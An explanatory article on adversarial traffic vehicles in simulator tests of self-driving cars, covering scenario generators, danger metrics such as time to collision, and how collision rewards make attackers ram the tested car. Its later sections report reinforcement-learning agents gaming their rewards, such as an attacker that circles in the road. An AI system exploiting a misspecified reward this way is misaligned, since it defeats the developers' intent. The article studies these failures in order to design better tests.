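# Adversarial traffic vehicles in autonomous driving tests and the problem of unrealistic collisions

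## Testing a self-driving car against simulated traffic that attacks it

Developers of self-driving cars test them in simulators as well as on the road. In one common kind of simulator test, a computer program steers a second vehicle near the tested car to cause a crash. If the tested car crashes, its developers may have found a fault. But a program rewarded for any crash will also cause crashes in which the tested car did nothing wrong, such as by driving into its side. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to produce crashes from which developers learn something about the tested car.

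The automated driving system (ADS) is the software and hardware that drive the car, which is called the ego vehicle. Every other vehicle in the simulation is an NPC vehicle, after the "non-player characters" of video games. An attacker is an NPC vehicle that a program controls to endanger the ego vehicle. A scenario is one simulated traffic episode. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides a scenario into the fixed surroundings (road shape, signs, traffic lights), the starting state of everything that moves, and what the moving things then do. Many dangerous scenarios contain a cut-in, a lane change that puts one vehicle directly in front of another. Its danger depends largely on the gap (the bumper-to-bumper distance between the two vehicles) and the closing speed (the rate at which the gap shrinks).

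### Why the road supplies too few dangerous encounters

The obvious way to find out whether an ADS is safe is to let it drive and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far it would have to drive. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death at that rate, the chance of driving n miles without one is R to the power n. To claim with 95% confidence that their ADS is no deadlier than human drivers, developers must drive it without a death until that chance falls below 5%. This takes n = ln(0.05)/ln(R) miles, or about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

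That is the easier test, because it only sets an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the developers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Crashes and injuries are easier to measure because they are more common (there are 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles), and Kalra and Paddock thought that a few million failure-free miles could support some conclusions about them.

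Ten years later, one company has driven almost the first of these distances. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi firm, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over those miles it had 0.01 crashes per million miles in which somebody was killed or seriously hurt, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The benchmark leaves out freeways. Waymo calculated these figures itself, though from crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of the American car insurers, covered roughly 50 million driverless miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Road evidence can now settle quite a lot about the more common kinds of crash, but not yet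 about deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, and according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), it still lacks the miles to separate them.

These figures come from very few events, which is a problem for an engineer who wants to improve an ADS. A rate of 0.01 per million miles over 271 million miles comes to about three serious crashes, regardless of who caused them. That is good for passengers but gives the engineer very little to test with. The crash data also arrive only after the software has been on the road. Waymo describes the road record as retrospective and uses other methods to decide whether a new software release is ready before it carries anyone.

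Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that almost all driving is uneventful and teaches developers next to nothing about emergencies. They prove a theorem about how this affects the training of a neural network, in which a developer uses a batch of driving samples to estimate the direction in which to adjust the network. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the samples is safety-critical and that the rest contribute nothing on average. Then an estimate from the whole batch has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate from the critical samples alone. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. The theorem assumes that the size of a sample's contribution is unrelated to whether the sample is critical, which Liu and Feng think is most plausible early in training. They also note that critical samples should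 include near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show what the ADS did right, and that the quiet stretch before a crash may hold no information. Both points apply to testing as well as training.

In a simulator, developers can skip the uneventful driving and start an episode a few seconds before the trouble. They can run it again with one thing changed, and crash as often as they like without hurting anyone. The simplest simulators replay a recording, in which the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. The replay becomes unrealistic as soon as the ADS behaves differently from the original driver. If it brakes earlier, for example, the recorded car behind it doesn't react and may drive straight through it. In closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles can respond to the ego vehicle, so the car behind can brake too, and an attacker can react to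 an evasive move. This requires a model of how the other vehicles respond, and Liu and Feng warn that errors in such models make simulated traffic differ from real traffic.

### Three ways to obtain dangerous scenarios

Developers have to create the dangerous scenarios they run in a simulator, and Ding and colleagues sort the ways of doing so into data-driven, knowledge-based and adversarial generation. In data-driven generation, developers replay recorded traffic, vary it at random, or fit a statistical model to it and draw new scenarios from the model. The resulting scenarios tend to look like real driving, but few are dangerous because the recordings contain few dangerous moments. In knowledge-based generation, experts use traffic law and physics to write the scenarios or the rules for them. They can make the scenarios as dangerous as they like, but they will mostly cover dangers they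 already know about. In adversarial generation, a program searches for attacker behaviour that endangers the ego vehicle. It runs a scenario against the ADS, scores how much danger the ego vehicle was in, changes the attacker's behaviour, and runs the scenario again. This search can find failures that experts didn't foresee and that aren't in the recordings.

Ding and colleagues write the search as a maximisation. Let x be a scenario, F(x) the control commands with which the ADS responds to it, and g the criticality objective, a score of how dangerous the outcome was. The search looks for the distribution of scenarios that maximises the expected value of g(F(x)). The formula does not require the attacker to drive as people do or to leave the ego vehicle a way out. A developer who wants either has to build it into the score or restrict the scenarios that the search may consider. Ding and colleagues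 point out that with a badly chosen score, the search returns scenarios that are either trivial for the ADS or too rare to matter on real roads.

### Two crashes that say little about the tested car

*AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses two scenes to illustrate what goes wrong in adversarial testing, and holds that current methods produce such scenes in quantity. In the first, an NPC vehicle draws level with an ego vehicle that is holding its lane at a steady speed, then steers into its doors. In the second, an NPC vehicle a little way ahead in the next lane waits until the ego vehicle has almost caught up, then cuts in with a few metres to spare, and the ego vehicle runs into its back. *AuthSim* attributes both scenes to criticality objectives that reward any form of attack, whereas its own method rewards the attacker for where it drives. It also argues that the ego vehicle often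 can't escape whatever it does. That is fair for many such crashes, but a vehicle that cuts in a few metres ahead and then pulls away is no threat, and an ego vehicle attacked from the side may have an empty lane on its other side.

A developer might run ten thousand scenarios and report a thousand crashes. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue convincingly that such a count mixes real failures of the autonomous driving system with crashes caused by the attacker's impossible manoeuvres and crashes that no human driver could reasonably have avoided.

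An ADS that brakes half a second after a hazard appears and one that takes two seconds may crash equally often against an attacker that rams the ego vehicle's doors, so the collision count can miss a difference that matters to developers. A more effective attacker or a longer search will also raise the count, even when the ADS hasn't changed.

The number of crashes in an adversarial test does not measure how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic, because the attacker searches for scenarios that cause trouble. A thousand crashes in ten thousand runs does not mean that the car would crash in a tenth of its encounters, or in any other particular share of them. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) shows what estimating a crash rate would involve. It starts with a probability distribution over ordinary traffic and estimates the probability that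 a measure of safety falls below a threshold when traffic follows that distribution.

Waymo's road statistics count its crashes regardless of who was at fault. This is mostly reasonable because the robotaxis and the human drivers in the benchmark share the streets with the same public. Other people's mistakes happen at their natural rate, and the crashes they cause add to both counts. In an adversarial test, the other driver is included because it causes crashes, so ignoring fault becomes a problem.

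A developer who treats every simulated crash as realistic may also make the car worse. Liu and Feng note that an ADS becomes too cautious if it overestimates how often others behave dangerously. A car that has adapted to traffic full of vehicles trying to ram it could well brake for every vehicle that pulls alongside.

### Humanlike, avoidable, responsible

When researchers call a simulated crash "unrealistic" or "unreasonable", they may mean that no human would drive like the attacker, that the ego vehicle could not have avoided the crash, or that the attacker was responsible for it. These problems often occur together, and usually do in the side attack, but a crash can have one without the others.

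Human drivers sometimes fall asleep and drift into the car alongside, so this behaviour is humanlike, but the other car may have no way to avoid the crash. Hardly anyone weaves between two lanes every second for half a minute, but a car behind an NPC vehicle that does this has plenty of time to slow down. An ADS that hits the weaving vehicle has a real weakness, though one may doubt how much it matters on the road.

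Avoidability is also distinct from responsibility. A collision is avoidable if at least one physically possible response of the ego vehicle would have prevented it. Suppose an NPC vehicle changes lane without signalling, well ahead of the ego vehicle, and the ADS fails to brake although it has ample time. A court might put much of the blame on the driver who changed lane, but the developer of the ADS should still want to know about this crash more than about almost any other. In an example from the 2018 work on rare-event simulation, an out-of-control truck approaches from behind, and the ego vehicle can escape only by running a red light. That collision is physically avoidable too, but it would be odd to hold the ADS responsible for stopping at the light.

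The literature often conflates these questions. Within a few sentences, Yang and colleagues move from crashes that the ego vehicle cannot avoid, to crashes for which the NPC vehicle bears most of the responsibility, to scenarios that seldom occur in natural driving, as if these were all the same defect. Xiao and colleagues are more exact, but they use avoidability to assign responsibility. A collision counts against the ADS if a reference driver, a fixed model of a careful and competent driver, would have avoided it in the same scenario. A major advantage of this rule is that a computer can check it, but it differs from what a traffic court or an insurer means by responsibility because it does not consider whether the attacker broke the law. It also differs from physical avoidability, because a careful and competent driver needs time to react and will fail to avoid some collisions that were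 physically avoidable.

### A motorway example

The ego vehicle is driving on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Slightly ahead in the next lane, an NPC vehicle is driving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The ego vehicle is catching up at 5 metres per second and will pass without a collision if both vehicles stay in their lanes.

An attacker that controls the NPC vehicle can cut in early, while the gap is still long, or wait until only a few metres remain. It can also brake once it is in front, or let the ego vehicle draw level and then steer into its side. Early cut-ins are common in motorway driving, and the ego vehicle only has to ease off. If the cut-in comes late enough, the ego vehicle cannot brake in time. Between these extremes is a range of gaps at which an alert driver avoids the crash but a slow one does not. A crash in that range is the kind from which a developer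 can learn something about the ADS.

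## How the attacking vehicle is chosen and steered

In the motorway example, an adversarial search starts with the two vehicles in neighbouring lanes. The program makes the NPC vehicle the attacker and gives it a first manoeuvre, such as cutting in when the gap has shrunk to 20 metres. It runs the scenario, scores it, changes the manoeuvre and repeats. A cut-in at 5 metres will score higher than one at 20, so later attempts will move towards shorter gaps. When the time runs out, the developer gets the highest-scoring scenarios.

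### The formula behind the loop

Written out in full, the maximisation that Ding and colleagues use is:

θ̂ = arg max E[g(F(x))], with x drawn from p_θ(x)

As before, x is a scenario, F(x) is the response of the ADS and g is the criticality objective. F runs perception, planning and control modules in sequence. Many versions of g use the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. g should rise as this time falls.

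The program draws each scenario x from the probability distribution p_θ(x), and the numbers in θ set the distribution's shape. In the motorway example, these could be the average gap at which the attacker cuts in and how much the gap varies between runs. E is the average score over many draws, and "arg max" selects θ̂, the θ for which that average is highest. A search for a single worst scenario is the special case in which p_θ assigns all probability to one x.

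In practice θ may be a list of manoeuvres, a path or the weights of a neural network. This choice determines which attacks the search can find.

### Genetic search over manoeuvres

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, discards most of the poor ones and recombines the rest. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies this to traffic. Its program takes as input a road, some NPC vehicles with starting positions, and a list of permitted manoeuvres: follow the lane, change lane, or speed up or slow down towards a target speed between 0 and 41 metres per second. A candidate is a timetable of manoeuvres for all the NPC vehicles. The program mutates a candidate by replacing one manoeuvre with a random one, and crosses two candidates by swapping one NPC vehicle from each.

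The score is the distance the ego vehicle can travel before it hits something, minus the distance it needs to stop under comfortable braking. For example, an ego vehicle at 20 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. With a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead, the score is +10, and with one 40 metres ahead it is −10. AV-Fuzzer searches for timetables that minimise the lowest score in a run. When a run comes close to a crash, AV-Fuzzer tries many small variations of it. When the scores stop falling, it draws 1,000 random timetables and restarts from those least like the ones it has already tried.

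Li and colleagues tested version 3.5 of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, on a simulated motorway and a city street. In 20 hours, at about 3.6 minutes a run, AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes. In the same time, a search based on reinforcement learning found five, and random manoeuvres produced one. AV-Fuzzer found 46 more crashes in the next 180 hours, all variants of the five types it had found in the first 20.

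The team judged that Apollo was at fault in all of these crashes and could have avoided them. I would not accept this for every type of crash without checking it.

In one type of collision, the car in front of Apollo hits a stationary car and stops immediately. Apollo, travelling at 41 km/h, starts to brake 7.3 metres away but needs 8.75 metres to stop. The team says Apollo had been following at a safe distance, and suggests that it swerve into the next lane if that lane is free. The crash is therefore avoidable in some traffic, but it is hardly Apollo's fault.

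MOSAT, from 2022, also builds scenarios from basic manoeuvres, but it uses a multi-objective genetic algorithm, which compares candidates on several scores at once. *PAFOT* (2024) says MOSAT aims to find scenarios that are diverse as well as adversarial. *PAFOT* also criticises both programs for often trying manoeuvres far from the ego vehicle, so that much of the search goes into bringing the traffic closer. Both programs can produce cut-ins, sudden braking and combinations of several vehicles' manoeuvres. Because they are limited to the listed manoeuvres, they cannot produce finer movements, such as a car drifting half a metre over the line and back.

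### Changing a recorded path

A program can also start from a recording, which already contains plausible traffic, and alter a vehicle's path until the ADS gets into trouble. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) does this with six-second extracts from drives recorded in several North American cities, in which the ego vehicle had to deal with other traffic. It chooses the attacker by a rule of thumb, such as picking the closest vehicle that can reach the ego vehicle. It then varies the attacker's acceleration and the curvature of its path within set limits, and uses a simple model of how a car turns to convert these values into a path. Each attacker gets one fixed path, which can include small nudges that AV-Fuzzer has no manoeuvre for.

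The program also edits the recorded laser scans to match the attacker's new position, so the attack tests perception as well as planning. In one example, the program changed a bus's movement, and the ego vehicle hit a pedestrian.

AdvSim rejects any attacker path that would hit other traffic or the path that the ego vehicle took in the recording. This leaves the ego vehicle at least one way to avoid a collision, which is to drive as it did originally. Even so, the average collision rate of four driving systems rose from 13.9% in the original scenes to 32.8% in the altered ones. The collision rate also depended on the search method. Against one of the systems, Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores to decide what to try next, reached 28.5% with 75 trials per scene, while a genetic algorithm reached 23.3% with 1,600. STRIVE, another generator, keeps attacks plausible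 by searching within a learned model of traffic.

In the experiment, each driving system received one second of sensor data and produced a five-second plan, which the simulator carried out in full. An ADS in a car replans continually, so it might have braked in time in some of these scenes. Later generators mostly run the ADS in closed-loop simulation, where it can replan.

### Making rare human manoeuvres common

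Human drivers rarely do dangerous things, but a program can make dangerous actions more frequent in tests without inventing new behaviour. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, which describes a test environment called NADE. They used motorway driving data from Michigan to calculate how often drivers in a given situation chose each of 33 actions: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and +2 metres per second squared. Most NPC vehicles in NADE choose their actions with these probabilities. At critical moments, the program selects the vehicle whose possible manoeuvres pose the greatest challenge to the ego vehicle and makes its dangerous actions more likely.

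The resulting traffic has far more dangerous manoeuvres than natural traffic, so the raw share of crashes is far too high. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, corrects for this. At each altered moment, p is the natural probability of the action the attacker took, and q is the raised probability with which the program chose it. Each run's weight w is the product of p/q over all the altered moments. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

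Suppose one driver in 10,000 would cut in at a certain moment, and the program raises this to one in ten. Each run with the cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If 50 of 1,000 runs end in a crash after the cut-in, the raw rate is 5%, but the corrected rate is 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Ordinary simulation would produce one such crash per 20,000 runs on average.

The weights become unreliable if the program alters too many actions, because their product then varies widely from run to run. Feng and colleagues therefore leave most vehicles' actions unchanged most of the time. They justify this with American accident records from 2018, in which crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries. In their motorway simulation, NADE reached the same accuracy as natural traffic with a test several orders of magnitude shorter.

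NADE can produce only attacks that appear in the driving data. A manoeuvre that no driver in the data made has a natural probability of zero, so it would add nothing to the crash rate even if the program tried it. The rate also applies only to the conditions the data cover, which here are dry motorways in daylight.

Some of the same researchers later used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule for what to do in each situation. As Liu and Feng described, the uneventful samples swamp the few that matter. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore removed the uneventful samples when training NPC vehicles. Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, gives a driver running a red light as an example of what stays in the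 training data. The method again starts from human driving data, but it produces a trained policy that can attack across a succession of traffic situations. Feng and colleagues designed it so that testers can still recover an unbiased crash rate, and for that purpose it has largely superseded the 2021 version of NADE.

### Generators with diffusion and language models

More recent generators use the kinds of models that produce images and text. DiffScene (2025) uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible set of vehicle paths remains. A developer can steer this process towards dangerous scenarios. LLM-Attacker (2025) uses several language models to decide which vehicles should attack. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) review this work in *KG-ASG* and object that such generators rarely specify which vehicle should cause the crash and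 what the others should contribute.

KG-ASG assigns these roles before the first run. Its input is a nine-second scene from Waymo's published driving data. A risk score narrows down the nearby vehicles. A small language model, fine-tuned on about 1,500 examples, then chooses a type of collision, one primary attacker and up to two supporting vehicles. A supporting vehicle might block the next lane or press from behind, but it may not touch the ego vehicle. A separate model proposes 32 candidate paths. The program discards those that break its rules on roads, signals and vehicle motion, then picks among the rest according to the assigned roles.

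If the ego vehicle escapes, the program revises the attack and runs the scene again, up to five times. If the vehicle escaped by braking early, the program delays the danger to leave less room to brake. If it escaped by steering, the program strengthens the block at the side.

The roles make the crashes easier to interpret. With the same number of vehicles but no language model to assign roles, 43.6% of the scenarios contained collisions with more than one vehicle. KG-ASG reduced this to zero, while the share of scenarios that ended in a crash barely changed (93.0% against 92.6%). In these runs, the ego vehicle followed a recorded path and could not react. Against three controllers that could react, the attacks succeeded in 39% to 47% of scenarios at first and in 52% to 55% after the revisions.

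I find the method less convincing as a test of the ADS.

When the ego vehicle escapes a collision, the method's revisions block that escape, and no step checks that the vehicle still has another. "Primary attacker" means only the vehicle that hits the ego vehicle, which need not be at fault. Even after filtering, 19.4% of the final scenarios exceeded the limit for sideways acceleration.

### Fixed or reselected, scripted or reactive

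AdvSim and KG-ASG choose the attacker before the run and keep it throughout. On a motorway, for example, an ego vehicle that starts 20 metres behind the attacker and gains 5 metres per second catches up in four seconds. After the ego vehicle has passed, the attacker can cause a crash only by speeding up and hitting it from behind or from the side. A program that reselects the attacker, as NADE does, can switch to the next vehicle ahead, which is already in a position to cut in. CARS, a newer generator, has a component dedicated to selecting the attacker.

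With reselection, the ego vehicle may meet one hostile driver after another, and two attacks within a few seconds can leave it no room to escape. NADE corrects for this by giving an unlikely series of manoeuvres very little weight in the crash rate, but a search that only collects crashes has no such correction.

The attacker's motion can also be scripted or reactive. AV-Fuzzer and AdvSim fix it before the run starts, and KG-ASG changes it only between runs. A developer can run exactly the same scripted attack against two versions of the ADS, but the attack depends on the ego vehicle being in the expected place at the expected time. Wang and colleagues tried AdvSim attacks designed for one driving system on the others. One system crashed in 32.0% of the scenes designed for it, 6.8% to 14.0% of those designed for the other three, and 8.5% of the unaltered scenes. A new software version may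 therefore pass old scripted attacks only because the vehicle arrives half a second later.

A reactive attacker chooses its next action while the simulation is running. The NPC vehicles in NADE do this, and *DynNPC* (2024) also generates NPC behaviour dynamically. Such an attacker can adjust its timing when the ego vehicle slows down, so a small change in the ADS no longer defeats the attack. It can also follow the ego vehicle into the lane it is escaping to, making an avoidable collision unavoidable. Ding and colleagues describe a trade-off between the flexibility of a policy and the controllability of a fixed path.

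### How a coarse set of actions produces swerves

Suppose a program controls the attacking vehicle by choosing one of five actions every half second: steer left, steer right, brake fully, accelerate fully or hold speed. Steering accelerates the car sideways at 4 metres per second squared, which is a hard turn but possible on a dry road.

A single "steer left" command sets the car moving left at 2 metres per second, and there is no gentler option. If the program then holds the speed and steers right to straighten up, the car crosses a 3.5-metre lane in a little over two seconds, whereas a human driver often takes about five. The program also cannot steer and slow down at the same time, so an attacker that needs to end up in front of the ego vehicle at a lower speed has to swerve across and brake fully as separate steps, in either order.

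Early in training, a reinforcement-learning program picks its actions more or less at random. Two of the five actions are steering actions, so a five-second run of ten choices has only a 0.6% chance (0.6 to the power of ten) of containing no swerve. By comparison, Feng and colleagues found about 14,000 lane changes in 186 million data points of human motorway driving.

A longer list of actions helps only if it includes gentler steering. NADE has 31 accelerations but two lane changes, and its simulator completes each lane change within one second. To move 3.5 metres sideways in that time and finish with no sideways speed, a car needs a sideways acceleration of at least 14 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. NADE takes the frequency of its cut-ins from human drivers, but the ego vehicle gets much less warning of each one than it would on a real motorway.

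## Why rewarding any collision produces side attacks and abrupt lane changes

Gentler controls would not stop an attacker from ramming the ego vehicle if ramming earned the highest score. The score comes from the criticality objective. Yang and colleagues name three widely used ones: time to collision (TTC), time to brake (TTB) and the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC). These began as measures of danger in ordinary traffic. John Hayward, for example, introduced TTC in 1972 to identify near misses. In an adversarial search, the attacker tries to make these measures as extreme as possible.

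### Three measures of danger

Let d be the gap, v the closing speed and a the hardest braking of which the ego vehicle is capable. If both vehicles would otherwise hold their speeds, then:

TTC = d / v

TTB = d / v − v / (2a)

DRAC = v² / (2d)

TTC is the time until the vehicles touch, and it is infinite if the gap isn't shrinking. TTB is how long the ego vehicle can wait before it has to brake as hard as possible. Full braking takes v/a seconds to remove the closing speed, and the gap shrinks by v²/(2a) during that time, so the ego vehicle must start braking while it still has that much room. Subtracting this distance from d and dividing by v gives TTB. DRAC is the constant deceleration that would remove the closing speed just as the gap runs out.

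In the motorway example, the closing speed is 5 metres per second. Yang and colleagues limited their ego vehicle's braking to 4 metres per second squared. With that limit, the attacker's cut-in produces these values:

| Gap at cut-in | TTC | TTB | DRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4.0 s | 3.4 s | 0.63 m/s² |
| 10 m | 2.0 s | 1.4 s | 1.25 m/s² |
| 3 m | 0.6 s | too late | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.2 s | too late | 12.5 m/s² |

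At 10 metres, the ego vehicle only has to slow down gently, but at 3 metres it needs slightly more braking than the simulator allows, so braking alone cannot prevent the crash. Real cars can often brake harder than that. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) describes an emergency braking rule that requests 10 metres per second squared when TTC falls to 0.7 seconds or less. An ego vehicle with such brakes could avoid the 3-metre crash by reacting within 0.35 seconds. The simulator's braking limit can therefore determine whether a simulated crash counts as unavoidable.

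TTC alone does not show how dangerous a situation is. According to *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation*, a driver who starts an evasive manoeuvre at a TTC of 0.6 seconds is too late to avoid a frontal collision, even on a dry road. This is true at high closing speeds. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, a TTC of 0.6 seconds means a gap of 12 metres and a DRAC of almost 17 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can achieve. In the motorway example, the same TTC gives a DRAC of only 4.2.

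The simple formulas also ignore acceleration, which *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) includes in its calculation of TTC. If the attacker cuts in at 10 metres and immediately brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the ego vehicle does nothing, the vehicles touch after 1.3 seconds. The simple formula gives 2.0 seconds when the braking starts.

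Yang and colleagues give the formula for TTB as TTC + v_rel/(2a), where v_rel is the relative speed. They cite *Situation assessment algorithm for a collision prevention assistant* (Hillenbrand, Kroschel and Schmid, 2005), which presents a method tailored to braking. The plus sign is correct if v_rel is the leading vehicle's speed minus the following vehicle's, because that difference is negative while the gap is closing. But Yang and colleagues subtract the speeds in the opposite order in their formula for TTC. If they do the same here, the plus sign should be a minus.

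With the wrong sign, the formula would give the ego vehicle in the 3-metre example 1.2 seconds to start braking, although the crash comes after 0.6 seconds. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) rules this out by defining TTB as the latest moment, no later than the collision, at which braking still works. The mistake would also change what the attacker learns. For any given gap, the misprinted score is lowest when DRAC equals the ego vehicle's braking limit, so closing in faster than that would count as safer. Yang and colleagues do not say which sign they used, so their TTB results call for caution.

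### Waiting until the last moment

The explanation below of how such objectives lead to the side attack and the late cut-in is an inference from the formulas. Yang and colleagues don't work through the formulas to show this.

All three formulas describe one vehicle following another. While the attacker drives straight ahead in the next lane, there is no collision to predict, so TTC is infinite and there is no need to brake. When the attacker enters the ego vehicle's lane, the score jumps to the value for the gap at that moment. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the related criticism that such measures treat only vehicles on a collision course as critical.

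Suppose the ego vehicle starts 20 metres behind the attacker. The gap shrinks by 5 metres every second, and the attacker is not penalised for waiting. If it cuts in after 2 seconds, the gap is 10 metres and DRAC jumps to 1.25. Waiting 3.4 seconds leaves a gap of 3 metres and a DRAC of 4.2, and waiting 3.8 seconds leaves 1 metre and a DRAC of 12.5. The score keeps rising until the vehicles touch, instead of peaking at a gap that an alert driver could handle and a slow one could not, so a successful search will find later and later cut-ins.

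If the attacker waits longer than four seconds, the ego vehicle begins to draw level, and the same steering movement takes the attacker into the ego vehicle's side. An attacker can therefore turn an abrupt lane change into a side attack by steering half a second later, even though the two look like different kinds of bad driving.

Time to collision (TTC) does not account for the ego vehicle's brakes. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) shows whether braking could prevent a collision, because a value above the vehicle's braking limit means that it could not. But a reward based on DRAC keeps rising past that limit, so the attacker is rewarded most for cut-ins that the ego vehicle cannot avoid by braking.

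A more general version of TTC, which predicts both vehicles' paths in two dimensions, would also detect danger from the side. But it would give the attacker another incentive to steer sideways into the ego vehicle, since two cars a metre and a half apart can have a very short time to collision.

### Why a bonus for contact favours ramming

Some developers also reward the collision itself, because an attacker rewarded only for being dangerously close may score highest by staying close without touching the ego vehicle. Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards over all the time steps of a run, and a crash often ends the run. A bonus for contact removes the incentive to avoid a crash, but the attacker then scores highest by touching the ego vehicle in whatever way is most reliable.

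Two 1.85-metre-wide cars centred in neighbouring 3.5-metre lanes are 1.65 metres apart. An attacker that has matched the ego vehicle's speed and accelerates sideways at 4 metres per second squared covers this distance in 0.9 seconds. Even if the ADS reacts instantly and brakes at the same rate, the ego vehicle drops back by only 1.65 metres in that time. This is much less than the length of a car, so the ego vehicle gets hit unless it was already almost clear of the attacker. It might escape by steering away if the lane on its other side is empty.

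The 10-metre cut-in causes a crash only if the ADS makes a serious mistake. Suppose this happens once in a hundred attempts, while the side attack succeeds nine times in ten. With a 100-point collision bonus, the attacker earns an average of one point per cut-in and 90 per side attack. The incentive to ram the ADS grows as it gets better at handling fair attacks. The bonus is the same regardless of which vehicle struck the other or whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision.

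Experiments by Yang and colleagues support this account only in part. In lane-change crashes, attackers trained on TTC cut in at 4.6 metres on average, but the ego vehicle ran into the other vehicle in most crashes under all three objectives. Their program gives priority to slower vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle when selecting attackers, which may explain this result, since a late cut-in is often the quickest attack for such vehicles.

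### Making the attacker pay for breaking the rules

The best evidence that the reward itself causes ramming comes from an experiment that changed one number in it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, simulated an ego vehicle trying to move one lane to the left within 300 metres and 30 seconds. One NPC vehicle drove ahead of it in its own lane, and two others drove in the lane it wanted to enter. A reinforcement-learning program operated the accelerators and brakes of all three NPC vehicles. Their reward at each time step was:

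r_adv = −r_ego + β × r_rule

The ego vehicle's performance, r_ego, is 100 when it completes the lane change, −50 when it crashes, and a tenth of its speed at any other time. The attackers receive the negative of r_ego. The second term in their reward, r_rule, is −50 if they break a traffic law and zero otherwise, and β sets the weight of this penalty. With β at zero, the attackers gain what the ego vehicle loses. Chen and colleagues reject that reward because the attackers may learn to rush at the ego vehicle. They argue that such crashes are unlikely on real roads and that a tester learns little from them.

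The attackers earn 50 points for causing a crash lawfully, whatever β is. If they break the law in the same time step, they earn 50 − 50β points. That is 0 when β is 1 and 45 when β is 0.1, almost as much as for a lawful crash.

Chen and colleagues trained attackers with different values of β and found that the crash rate fell as β rose. The rate was particularly high at β = 0.1, where the following car in the target lane learned to accelerate suddenly into the ego vehicle. This crash earned 45 points even though the following car would have been to blame.

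This experiment shows that ramming can emerge even when the attacker controls only its accelerator and brake, so a coarse set of steering actions is not needed to explain it. Because the attackers could not steer, they could not cut in or swerve into the ego vehicle, and the result does not directly demonstrate the two crashes that Yang and colleagues describe.

With β at 1, the attackers were still dangerous enough to reveal a large difference between two ego-vehicle controllers, so the fall in the crash rate is no reason to prefer a low β. One controller followed rules about how large a gap it needed before changing lanes, and the other had learned when to change lanes by reinforcement learning. Both completed more than 99% of their lane changes in ordinary simulated traffic. Against the attackers, the rule-based controller completed only 7.1%, mostly because the NPC vehicles boxed it in,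 but it avoided a crash in most runs. The learned controller crashed in 90.6% of runs. It had two faults that a developer can address. Sometimes it drove too aggressively into the vehicles ahead, and sometimes it stopped even though it had a safe gap to move into.

### The car that drove in circles

Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020), in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, trained a self-driving car (the ego vehicle) and an attacker against each other. The attacker started some distance ahead of the ego vehicle, facing it. It earned points for driving fast along the road towards the ego vehicle, for being close to it, and most of all for hitting it. It lost points for hitting anything else. The simulation ignored traffic law.

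Gupta and colleagues wanted the attacker to drive towards the ego vehicle and hit it head-on. When they rewarded only speed, closeness and collision, it learned instead to circle in the road at top speed, blocking the ego vehicle's route. They note that this would produce many collisions but little variety. They added penalties for straying from the planned route and for excessive steering, and a reward for approaching the ego vehicle's starting point. These changes made the attacker drive towards the ego vehicle, but did not make its driving lawful or its crashes avoidable.

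An early version of the ego vehicle's reward also caused constant crashes, because it rewarded speed in any direction and much of the vehicle's speed was across the lane. Gupta and colleagues corrected this by rewarding speed along the lane and penalising speed across it.

Reinforcement learning researchers know this problem well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vehicle that drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. It also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. TTC is useful for finding dangerous moments in traffic where nobody is trying to lower it, but it is a much less useful guide to which crashes matter when an attacker is lowering it on purpose.

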